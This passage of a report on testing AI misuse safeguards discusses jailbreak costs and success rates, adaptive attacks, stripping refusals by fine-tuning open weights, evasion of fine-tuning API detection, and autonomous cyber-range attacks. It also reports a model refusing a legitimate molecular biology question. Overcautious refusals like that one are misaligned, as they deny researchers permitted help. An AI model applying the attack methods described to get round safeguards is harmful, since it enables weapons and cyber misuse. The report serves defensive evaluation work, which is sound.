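Persistence can also change which model looks safer. In *proprietary problems*, Cisco, which sells AI security products, compared single requests with continued conversations on 15 closed models. The attack success rate differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of them. It rose from about 2% to 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from about 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, while Amazon's three Nova models resisted attacks better in the longer conversations.

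A model can also score well by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), an index that a benchmarking company launched in December, accounts for this by combining the refusal rate on harmful requests with the rate at which a model answers harmless requests on the same subjects. It gives the refusal rate more weight. Heron's company would need something similar, because many of its customers are security engineers whose ordinary work looks a lot like hacking.

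### How long does an expert need?

The time an expert needs to find a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across a range of harmful requests, is a better measure of how well safeguards resist a skilled and determined attacker. A much-quoted figure from AISI's trends report uses this measure. An expert took 10 minutes to break one system and more than 7 hours, about forty times as long, to break another released six months later.

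The comparison covers two leading systems from 2024 and 2025, and only requests about biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI doesn't name the systems, so readers can't tell whether the same company made both. The first had a weakness that was already public, but the expert had to invent a new attack for the second, so fixing one well-known weakness could account for much of the difference. The comparison is good evidence that a developer can make an expert's job much harder, but two systems are too few to establish a trend.

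AISI saw much less progress on other subjects and at some companies, and it has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested. Safeguards also don't seem to improve by themselves as models get smarter. In data from a public attack contest, a model's score on a science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. AISI thinks the effort a company puts into its defences matters most.

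AISI argues that it is useful to measure how many hours experts need to break safeguards, even if they can break all of them, because strong safeguards can delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. Defenders can use the delay to prepare.

Expert hours are a seriously flawed measure because they count only the time the first attacker spends. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop such an attack, which seems right, but a novice who finds one online doesn't need to develop it.

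### What does a reliable jailbreak cost?

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks under the same conditions against Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, and estimated what it would cost an attacker, in dollars, to find one universal jailbreak for each.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) used 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The researchers built 1,500 jailbreaks from components, most of which they adapted from public sources. A computer combined the components at random for 1,000 jailbreaks, and one experienced red-teamer specified the other 500. Running every jailbreak on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers first tried each one on 8 requests per domain. Those that worked on at least half went on to 24 new requests,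 and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
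| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The estimated cost of finding a working jailbreak depends on the price of each query, how often attacks work, and how much the successful ones differ. If ten working jailbreaks are all minor variants of one idea, an attacker has only one idea to find, so the search costs more than it would if the ten were unrelated.

The tests found no universal jailbreak for Claude or GPT, so the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding one, if one exists. With no success in 1,000 random draws, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The components allow more than 100 million combinations, so the random test alone can't rule out 300,000 universal jailbreaks for either model. The expert-guided test makes such a number much less plausible, because none of its 500 jailbreaks were universal for Claude or GPT, while 231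 were universal for Gemini and 385 for Grok.

The dollar figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Heron's criminals, with $3,000, could pay for the search against Gemini ten times over, but they would first have to build something like the toolkit. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the figures as a guide to relative difficulty. The figures apply to an attacker who has a small budget and automated tools and doesn't care which model they use. For that attacker, the model with the weakest safeguards of the four matters most.

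The counts of universal jailbreaks for the weaker models are probably too low. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, they found that the automated graders had missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks. A jailbreak must score 75% to count as universal. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76% and barely count. In biology, where the graders missed a third, it would score 67% and not count. The misses can't be spread quite so evenly, because FAR.AI did find ten universal biological jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, but some near-universal ones very likely went uncounted.

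Timm and colleagues say the errors don't change how the models compare. This is convincing for Grok and Gemini, since the graders missed about the same share of successful jailbreaks for each. The miss rate couldn't be measured for Claude and GPT, because the staff read 200 answers from slightly earlier versions of those models and, after rechecking the disputed ones, found no successful jailbreaks. This is modest evidence that the graders didn't miss a large number of them.

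### A floor for safeguards

FAR.AI proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards based on the same set of attacks. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of these attacks reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty. Several developers already use the defences needed, and descriptions of them are public.

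A model that fails the standard lacks protections that its competitors have, but one that meets it may still be insecure. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems or use it to decide which models need closer scrutiny.

This is a sensible way to use the evidence, because a jailbreak that works proves much more than a search that finds nothing. But the standard depends on what other companies do and ignores how capable the model is, so a model too weak to help anybody could fail while an extremely dangerous one could pass. A developer would still have to take AISI's first step and work out what its own safeguards need to prevent.

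### Why a pass can mislead

If AISI's expert had given up on the second system after six hours, AISI would have recorded that its safeguards held. Every pass shows only that safeguards held for the time spent testing, whether or not the tester reports that time. Results also vary with the team and its tasks. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), people commonly rely on these results without clearly knowing where a study's assumptions stop holding.

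Testers also leave out whole kinds of attack. FAR.AI excluded adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the particular model and tend to be more complicated and expensive. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried one on three Claude models that the company protects with classifiers. It got past the classifiers on 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests. Claude Fable 5 is newer than those models, so it might have resisted the attack. FAR.AI's test doesn't show whether it would, although an attacker with enough money and patience would certainly try an adaptive attack.

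A pass also applies only to the subjects tested. FAR.AI picked weapons and hacking partly because developers have worked hardest on safeguards there, and reasoned that a model with weak protection in those areas probably has weak protection elsewhere. But strong protection in those areas doesn't imply strong protection elsewhere. AISI often found it much easier to break a model on subjects other than biology, and even within a subject, models sometimes answered a malicious request with no jailbreak at all. Testing only biology would have suggested a large improvement from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5, because FAR.AI, with expert guidance, found ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, it found about as many for Grok 4.5 as for Grok 4.3, or more.

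Some safeguard tests try to exclude requests that could be innocent. Half of the requests in FAR.AI's test are plainly harmful. Outside experts checked the other, more technical half for plausible legitimate uses, and the team revised any request that had one. Artificial Analysis likewise restricts its index to harms that almost everyone condemns. These limits are reasonable because a test needs clear right answers, and nobody can say whether a model should have refused a request that a student and a terrorist might word identically. But attackers benefit from this ambiguity. If one of Heron's criminals asks it to find the flaws in a piece of software, the request is the same one a security engineer makes every day. The criminal needs no jailbreak, so a red team that counts jailbreaks will miss this misuse. Access safeguards and account monitoring might catch it, but GovAI notes that current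 evaluations mostly concern safeguards in the model itself and don't cover all of these other layers.

Finally, the safeguards may change. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government barred non-US citizens from using it, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restriction to a cybersecurity jailbreak that has since been addressed. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, and FAR.AI's published results date from the week of 13 July. The clean result therefore applies to Fable after the repair, and a test in early June might have gone differently.

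Much smaller changes can also matter. In Cisco's study, switching on the reasoning mode of Grok 4.1 Fast cut the success rate of attacks in long conversations by about 45 percentage points. A customer who uses the model through someone else's app may not know which setting is on. GovAI recommends reporting results for each major version of a product available to customers, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tests models before release, asks to test a version as close as possible to the one customers will use.

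Outsiders often can't check how well a test matches the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that developers vary widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards, and that evidence of how well safeguards work across real uses is limited.

### How useful is a forced answer?

All of this makes a pass weaker evidence of safety than it looks, but a failure can also mislead. A model may comply with a harmful request but give bad advice. AISI warns that compliance may be weak evidence of risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could follow it.

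Some testers grade how detailed the answers are. FAR.AI's graders checked that an answer was helpful, stayed on topic, and contained at least half of the harmful points on a prepared list. This is stricter than counting any answer that isn't a refusal, but it doesn't show that the details are correct. Timm and colleagues say they didn't test accuracy or uplift. This omission matters most in threat models involving a novice in biology or chemistry, who, unlike a hacker, can't easily tell a wrong answer from a right one.

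Researchers call the loss of answer quality under a jailbreak the *jailbreak tax*. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured it by jailbreaking models on questions with known answers, and found that some attacks made the model up to 91% less useful. More capable models did no better. These results gave developers reason to hope that many successful jailbreaks would be nearly useless to the attacker.

Newer evidence suggests that the most capable models lose little performance when jailbroken. Zhu and colleagues tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost 33.1% of its performance on average. The strongest, Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning effort, lost 7.7%, and only about 2% under the adaptive attack. Most of their jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, whereas earlier studies had relied mainly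 on academic attacks, which may partly explain why the two papers disagree. The universal jailbreaks that AISI finds also produce answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a safety case shouldn't rely on the jailbreak tax. That seems right for knowledge questions, although their method slightly favours the attacker. They tried ten ways of prompting for each jailbreak and kept the best score, but an attacker without the answer key wouldn't know which way had scored best.

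Long tasks may be different. Jailbreaks lowered performance more on questions that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary experiment with Opus 4.6 working as an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks lowered its performance by 40% on average.

With safeguards off, Heron solved 23 of 50 tasks, and the threshold was 20. A loss of 7.7% would leave it at about 21, still over the threshold, while a loss of 40% would leave it at about 14, well under. The cyber range tasks are agent work, so the larger loss may be the better estimate, but that figure comes from one early experiment on a different model. The company could measure the actual loss by rerunning the 50 tasks on the product it plans to sell, using one of the red team's four jailbreaks before that jailbreak is fixed.

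## What changes when someone can retrain the model?

Heron's red team attacked the finished product. An attacker who can change Heron's weights (its trained parameters) doesn't need a jailbreak to get around that product's safeguards, and may also be able to teach the model new skills. In that case, the capability team's score of 23 tasks would be a minimum for what the model could do.

### Who might retrain Heron?

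If the company publishes the weights, anyone can retrain the model, and the company can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Only the safeguards trained into the model go with it, and these resist tampering poorly. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, including five with defences meant to resist it. Every model was vulnerable to at least one kind. Scores for helpfulness with harmful requests, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose above 0.74, while the models kept at least 90% of their score on a general knowledge test. These are the worst results for each model across many settings, which is fair because an attacker can also try many settings and choose the most effective.

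Neither of Heron's teams would normally cover retraining. Red teams mostly work through prompts, and Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found in *The Safety Gap Toolkit* that developers of open-weight models typically test only the safety-trained version they are about to release. A capability team with a helpful-only model gets closer because it sees what Heron can do without refusals, but it doesn't see what an attacker could add by retraining the model.

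Some companies keep their weights private but sell fine-tuning. A customer supplies training examples, and the company trains and hosts a customised version. The company can still screen the examples and monitor the result, so it has more control than the publisher of an open model. But in *Fundamental limitations in defending LLM finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) judged current defences against misuse of these services ineffective, and they evaded the detection systems on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Customers can also accidentally weaken the model's refusals by training it on harmless data. Once a customer has fine-tuned Heron, a test of the standard version no longer describes the model that customer uses. Testing the fine-tuning service is a job for the red team, because the company itself sells this way of changing the model, but the team will only do it if the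 service is included in the test's scope.

A thief who copies the weights can do everything that a user of an open model can. Anyone able to steal them from a well-defended company can probably also afford to retrain them, so the small criminal group in Heron's threat model is the wrong attacker to plan for. The red team's results are almost irrelevant to this kind of theft. The capability team's helpful-only score is the company's best estimate of what the thief could do with the model, and it is likely to be too low.

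The fourth person is an evaluator with permission to train the model, who poses no threat and can measure what the others might achieve. Without that permission, an evaluator can't tell whether Heron lacks a skill or could gain it with a little training. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls a worst-case test with adversarial fine-tuning a crucial step before an open-weight release. Such a test is a capability evaluation, but outside evaluators seldom get the access it requires. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied ready-made variants, including one without biological safeguards. These were enough to study the loss of refusals but not the effect of new training. Even an evaluator with full access can't show what attackers who are better at training models could achieve.

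### A developer attacks its own model

OpenAI ran such a test before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe training the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's safety framework, because they thought the model was far from the threshold and unlikely to reach it with a little more training.

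Fine-tuning easily cut the refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero without reducing general ability. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored 0 because it always refused, while the fine-tuned version beat the human expert baseline. A company that tested only the released model would have reported a score of 0.

The researchers compared their fine-tuned models with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" capability threshold. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

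In biology, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528. It was generally the strongest open model, but another open model came close on most tests.

In hacking, the extra training made hardly any difference. The score on professional-level contest problems rose slightly, within the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. No model, including o3, completed a cyber range without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed for general reasons, such as using its time poorly or stopping too soon.

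According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues say the results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

This was a much better test than counting refusals, but the conclusion depends on how safe o3 was. METR (2025) reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted 9. METR noted that o3 had already passed the expert baseline on three of four biology evaluations. The exception was ProtocolQA, a test of spotting errors in laboratory protocols, so much depended on that one test. The fine-tuned gpt-oss also scored below the experts on it. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore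 check that gpt-oss ranked below o3 on most tests, but not how far either model was from those thresholds.

The imagined attacker is also less extreme than "worst case" suggests. A million dollars is over 300 times what Heron's criminals have, but with open weights, someone else can do the training, for good reasons or bad, and publish the result for an attacker to use. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and releases the new weights, a case that OpenAI's threat model excluded. For an open-weight model, the budget in condition A should therefore be that of the richest group likely to publish its work, even if the worry is about criminals with little money.

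Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what gpt-oss can do, because their training sets were small, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't restore the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. But they also gave the rival open models no extra training. This overstated gpt-oss's advance over its rivals, which is the safer error.

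### How much do the safeguards hide?

Few developers could repeat OpenAI's study, but Dombrowski and colleagues offer a cheaper measure in the Safety Gap Toolkit, a free software package from FAR.AI. Let *c* be the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and *a* its accuracy on multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The model's *effective dangerous capability* is

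*E* = *c* × *a*

The *safety gap* is the value of *E* without safeguards minus its value with them.

The experiment used Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with size from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. The original models typically answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while those without safeguards answered up to 95%. If the smallest and largest models both went from answering 5% of these requests to answering 95%, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest.

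Most of the models stayed below 0.05 with safeguards on, whatever their size. A developer who tested only those versions would have seen no more danger in a model that needs a rack of servers than in one that can run on a phone. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

*E* is a rough measure. A model that guessed among four options would get a quarter of the questions right, so if it answered every request it would score 0.25. The multiplication also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on the harmless questions in the proxy, and Dombrowski and colleagues say that *E* will be too high if it isn't. They studied only two families of models, with fairly basic safeguards. One way of removing the safeguards also lowered accuracy on harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though another had almost no effect on it.

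The measure can also be too low, because the toolkit removes safeguards without teaching the model anything new. It estimates what an attacker can get with few resources, while OpenAI's study tried to estimate what a well-funded attacker can get. A developer could reasonably start with the toolkit and run the fuller study if the stripped model comes near a threshold.

### Can a developer leave the knowledge out?

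Refusals are easy to train away partly because the model still has the knowledge it is refusing to share. A developer can instead filter dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learns it. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic with material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as described in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*. Accuracy on a test of harmful capability fell by 33% relative to random guessing, and the model kept its useful abilities. AISI, working with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, found that filtering could make a model more than ten times as resistant to malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training.

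Filtering training data has to be thorough to work. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model without that cut, and found no sign that the cut had made gpt-oss worse at biology.

AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing weights. It summarises a study by AISI and academic researchers that tested how durable filtering is in protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. Biologists use these models to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Researchers had previously retrained filtered biological models and seen some abilities improve, but nobody knew how good those models would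 have been without the filter.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained with and without viral proteins in their data, at matched sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The filter worked as intended. As the models grew, the filtered ones gained only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. At the largest size, though, retroviruses were the only viral family for which the researchers could be confident that these predictions had got worse.

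Then they trained the filtered models on the missing data, which restored almost all of the lost performance. For the measure that took longest to recover, the computing cost about $1 for a model with 150 million parameters, about $14 for one with 650 million, and between $47 and $79 for the largest. The cost rose faster than the size of the model. If the trend continued, a model a hundred times larger than the largest would cost between $10,000 and $70,000 to restore, but that is a weak guess because it is based on only three sizes of one kind of model.

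Maiwald and colleagues note that none of this measures the ability to cause harm. They tested how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, and no benchmark yet connects such scores to biological risk. They also left out the cost of finding suitable data, which is small for proteins because most of the data is public. For a chatbot, someone would first have to assemble the dangerous material, which might stop a novice even if the computing were free. Maiwald and colleagues put the computing cost of undoing strong filtering in one language model of 6.9 billion parameters at under $100, so even a defence with ten times the resistance of a very weak one can be cheap to overcome.

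Other studies of biological models have reached similar conclusions. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations* (2025) found that fine-tuning could quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes an experiment in which fine-tuning partly restored the worrying abilities of Evo 2, a genome model whose developers had left some viral genomes out of its training data. GovAI adds that such retraining has historically taken time and skill, but that coding agents could lower this barrier.

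Filtering is still worth doing, because it reduces useful performance only slightly and means an attacker has to find both data and expertise. But a low score from a filtered model isn't enough to justify publishing its weights, because the developer also needs to know the score after someone has retrained the model on the removed data. Restricting access to the most dangerous data would help too, since the protein models mostly needed data from a virus family to get good at that family.

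### How long do a closed model's safeguards matter?

Even if Heron stays closed and nobody steals it, criminals kept out by its safeguards can wait for an open-weight model that is just as good. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in mid-2026 that the wait is 4 to 7 months. The leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, did about as well on hacking tests as closed models released that much earlier. For open models from most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

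The shorter end of the range comes from 70 separate hacking tasks and the longer end from cyber ranges, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it has few of them. AISI also says its tests probably underestimate the open models slightly, because it did no elicitation to improve their performance. An attacker who retrained one could therefore be less than 4 months behind. A slight underestimate seems plausible for hacking, because OpenAI's much greater effort on gpt-oss added very little. However, that was a single, older model, and AISI warns against applying its estimate beyond hacking.

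The gap between open and closed models could also widen again. AISI's comparison doesn't show whether open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. AISI also lists a later joint assessment with its American counterpart, which found the open-weight Kimi K3 still behind the leading US models.

If the estimate is right, Heron's safeguards can keep its hacking ability from criminals for about half a year. After that, an attacker who doesn't care which model they use can download one that does the same job, without having to get past a classifier or risk losing an account. It may also be cheaper to run. On tasks that both models always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task at advertised prices, compared with $12.50 for Claude Opus 4.5.

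This limits what a company can achieve with stronger safeguards. Raising the cost of a jailbreak from a few hundred dollars to $14,000 protects the capabilities that Heron has and open models lack, but does little about the rest. Stronger safeguards are still worthwhile because the protected capabilities are the most dangerous ones, and the protection shifts to more advanced capabilities with each new closed model. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. The delay only helps if defenders use it, so a company that wants credit for it in its safety case should be able to say who is doing what during those months.

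### Does the worst case settle whether to release?

Open weights have large benefits, many of which AISI lists despite its concern about misuse. Users can run a model privately, adapt it, and rely on it without fear that a provider will change or withdraw it. A hospital or power company can use one to search its own software for flaws without sending the code to anyone. Open weights also let many more people look for problems in the models, and some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights.

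Strict safeguards on closed models also hinder researchers. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models a question about preparing clinical samples for genetic analysis. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The open-weight models all answered, and a molecular biologist marked the best of them at 85%, above the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. This was one question with one marker, but such a refusal would delay a working scientist and protect nobody, since the answer was available elsewhere.

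Supporters of open release can also argue from *marginal risk*, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people can already do. If another open model is just as capable, withholding this one loses its benefits and prevents very little harm. OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss. The argument is strong when an equally capable model is available, and stronger if the developer gave both models the same extra training before comparing them.

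The argument that releasing a model adds little risk because a similar one is already available gets weaker when the existing model is only close in capability. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points higher on a test of dangerous biology than the best one before it. No single release adds much, but after ten releases the best open model scores 30 points higher, and nobody has decided whether the total increase is acceptable. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say that developers should also consider absolute risk.

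A worst-case test can't weigh the benefits of release, and it may assume an attacker who never appears. But it measures how dangerous the weights could become after retraining, and a developer can't recall them once they are released, so it makes sense to run one before releasing any weights that might be dangerous. If the retrained model is clearly below the threshold, the case for release is good. If it is over the threshold and no other open model is, the benefits would have to be extraordinary to justify release. The hard cases are models whose distance from the threshold is smaller than the uncertainty in the test.

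For those, AISI suggests releasing in stages. Heron's company could first offer the model through its own service, watch how people misuse it, and publish the weights later. After half a year, the company would know more about the risk. If open models are only 4 to 7 months behind on hacking, the release would probably also add less to that risk by then.

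## Who tests misuse that takes many steps or several models?

The criminals in Heron's threat model could use Heron together with a good open-weight model they have downloaded. They could give the open model any task that Heron refuses and let Heron, the more capable of the two, do the rest. Neither of the company's tests would detect this, because the capability team measured what Heron can do by itself and the red team looked only for help that Heron should have refused.

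A misuse chain can also use a single model. Breaking into a company's network involves learning what software the company runs, writing programs and sorting through many files, and system administrators ask coding agents for help with such tasks every day. A red team that judged the attacker's requests one at a time would rightly find nearly all of them acceptable.

The best public tests of whole chains of misuse come from AISI and a few research groups. Most are capability evaluations run with some safeguards off, so they show how far a model could take a harmful project but not whether a product's safeguards would stop it.

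### How one weak stage hides the danger

Suppose a harmful project has five stages and fails if any one of them fails. With Heron's help, a criminal has an 80% chance of completing each of four stages, but only a 10% chance of completing the fifth. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing the whole project is the product of all five:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1 ≈ 0.04

Then the company trains a better Heron, which raises the success rate on the weak stage to 80%. The chance of completing the project is now 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

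| Version of Heron | Average stage score | Chance of completing the project |
|---|---|---|
| Four stages at 80%, one at 10% | 66% | 4% |
| One of the strong stages raised to 100% | 70% | 5% |
| The weak stage raised to 80% | 80% | 33% |

The project becomes eight times as likely to succeed, but the average rises only 14 points, from 66% to 80%, so anyone tracking the average might think the change was minor. Perfecting one of the strong stages, by contrast, hardly helps the criminal.

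Real stages are rarely independent. A criminal who is good at one stage is probably good at the others too, so completing all five is more likely than multiplying their probabilities would imply. Criminals can also try again. Ten attempts at the 10% stage give a 65% chance of at least one success, which would raise the chance of completing the whole chain to about 27% without any change to Heron. But retrying only works if failures take little time or money and go unnoticed. Someone whose program crashes can fix it and run it again, but someone who sets off an alarm in a bank's network may not get another chance.

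The same arithmetic can help the company. If Heron reliably refuses to help with one essential stage, and the criminal can't manage that stage without help, what Heron does at the other four matters much less. The company therefore has good reason to look for such a bottleneck and guard it, which takes far less work than testing whole projects. This only works if the company knows which stage is the bottleneck and the criminal has no other model to use.

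### Whole attacks on a simulated network

A cyber range removes some of the guesswork about bottlenecks because the model has to get through every stage in the range. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. It has 32 steps and would take human professionals about 20 hours, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and became the first model to complete the attack, which it did in three of its ten runs.

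About a month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished six runs out of ten, twice the earlier rate, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to succeed at each one about 96.3% of the time to finish 3 runs in 10, and about 98.4% to finish 6 in 10. A tester who scored single steps would need very precise measurements to notice this change.

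| Range | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower (an industrial control system) | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
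| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far. The designers of The Last Ones had planted a route for attackers. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range has stronger security controls and no planted route, so the models had to find weaknesses that its designers didn't know about. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the work took five months. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. At $168 a run, the criminals Heron describes could afford 17 attempts.

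The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra is the clearest real example of a multi-step result that single tasks would have hidden. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the two models on individual hacking challenges. The average success rate rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting software flaws. Nobody would have guessed from those gains that Sol would fail Zero Energy every time and Astra would solve it in every completed run.

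Three conditions made Zero Energy easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what the public can get from either product. No defenders were watching the network or responding to the intrusion. Because of a mistake in the set-up, the models also started with more access than AISI intended.

The lack of defenders may matter most. Leaving out a stage of an attack affects a range's score in the same way as assuming that stage always succeeds. Irregular's third type of challenge was evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at it 52% of the time, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. If evasion were an extra stage with a 52% chance of success, a model that always completed Zero Energy would succeed about half the time. This is only an illustration, since Irregular's challenges weren't part of AISI's network, and half would still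 be an alarming success rate. But a company that wants to know how worried to be about well-staffed targets should ask for a range with defenders.

Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. This seems slightly inconsistent with the model's perfect record on Zero Energy, whose network AISI had also hardened. The two evaluators may have meant different things by "hardened". Another possible reason is that a whole network gives an attacker many more places to look for a weakness than a single well-protected target does.

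Even with these conditions, the Zero Energy results are strong evidence that the models can carry out a long attack without human help. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate on that network is at least 78% (at 95% confidence). The results are weaker evidence about other networks, since every run attacked the same one. AISI considers them consistent with OpenAI's judgement that both models reach its "Critical" threshold for hacking. AISI had expected the range to remain useful for much longer. Now that a model solves it every time, AISI can't use it to tell whether the next model is better, and a replacement may take months to build.

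### When the target is a person

Fraud is harder to simulate because its success depends on how the victim reacts, and researchers can't ethically steal from people to find out whether a script works. Fraud also takes many steps, and most of the messages involved are the sort that honest people send to friends, customers or colleagues.

AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* (2026) measures how far text-based models can assist in three complex scenarios. AISI designed the framework so that evaluators can apply it to many models. Testing these scenarios is much closer to how fraud works than asking a model for a single scam email and recording whether it refuses.

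A framework like this can show which stages of a fraud a model is good at. It can't establish how many victims would pay, which also depends on banks, telephone companies and how many people have already heard of the trick. A fraudster doesn't need a high success rate. If a model makes it cheap to approach 100,000 people, a chain of steps that works one time in a thousand still produces 100 victims. The cost of each attempt therefore matters as much in mass fraud as the chance of completing the chain, whereas that chance is what matters in hacking one particular network.

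### Do people get further with a model than without one?

Cyber ranges test what a model can do alone. In biology, a person still has to do the laboratory work, so the test is how much the model helps that person.

Suppose 20 of 100 novices finish a difficult laboratory task with Heron's help. Heron may be dangerous, or 20 of them might have finished with a search engine instead. To tell which, researchers need a *control group* of people who attempt the same task without the model. They assign people to the two groups at random so that the groups have similar skill, patience and experience on average. If 5 of 100 people in the control group finish, Heron has probably made a large difference.

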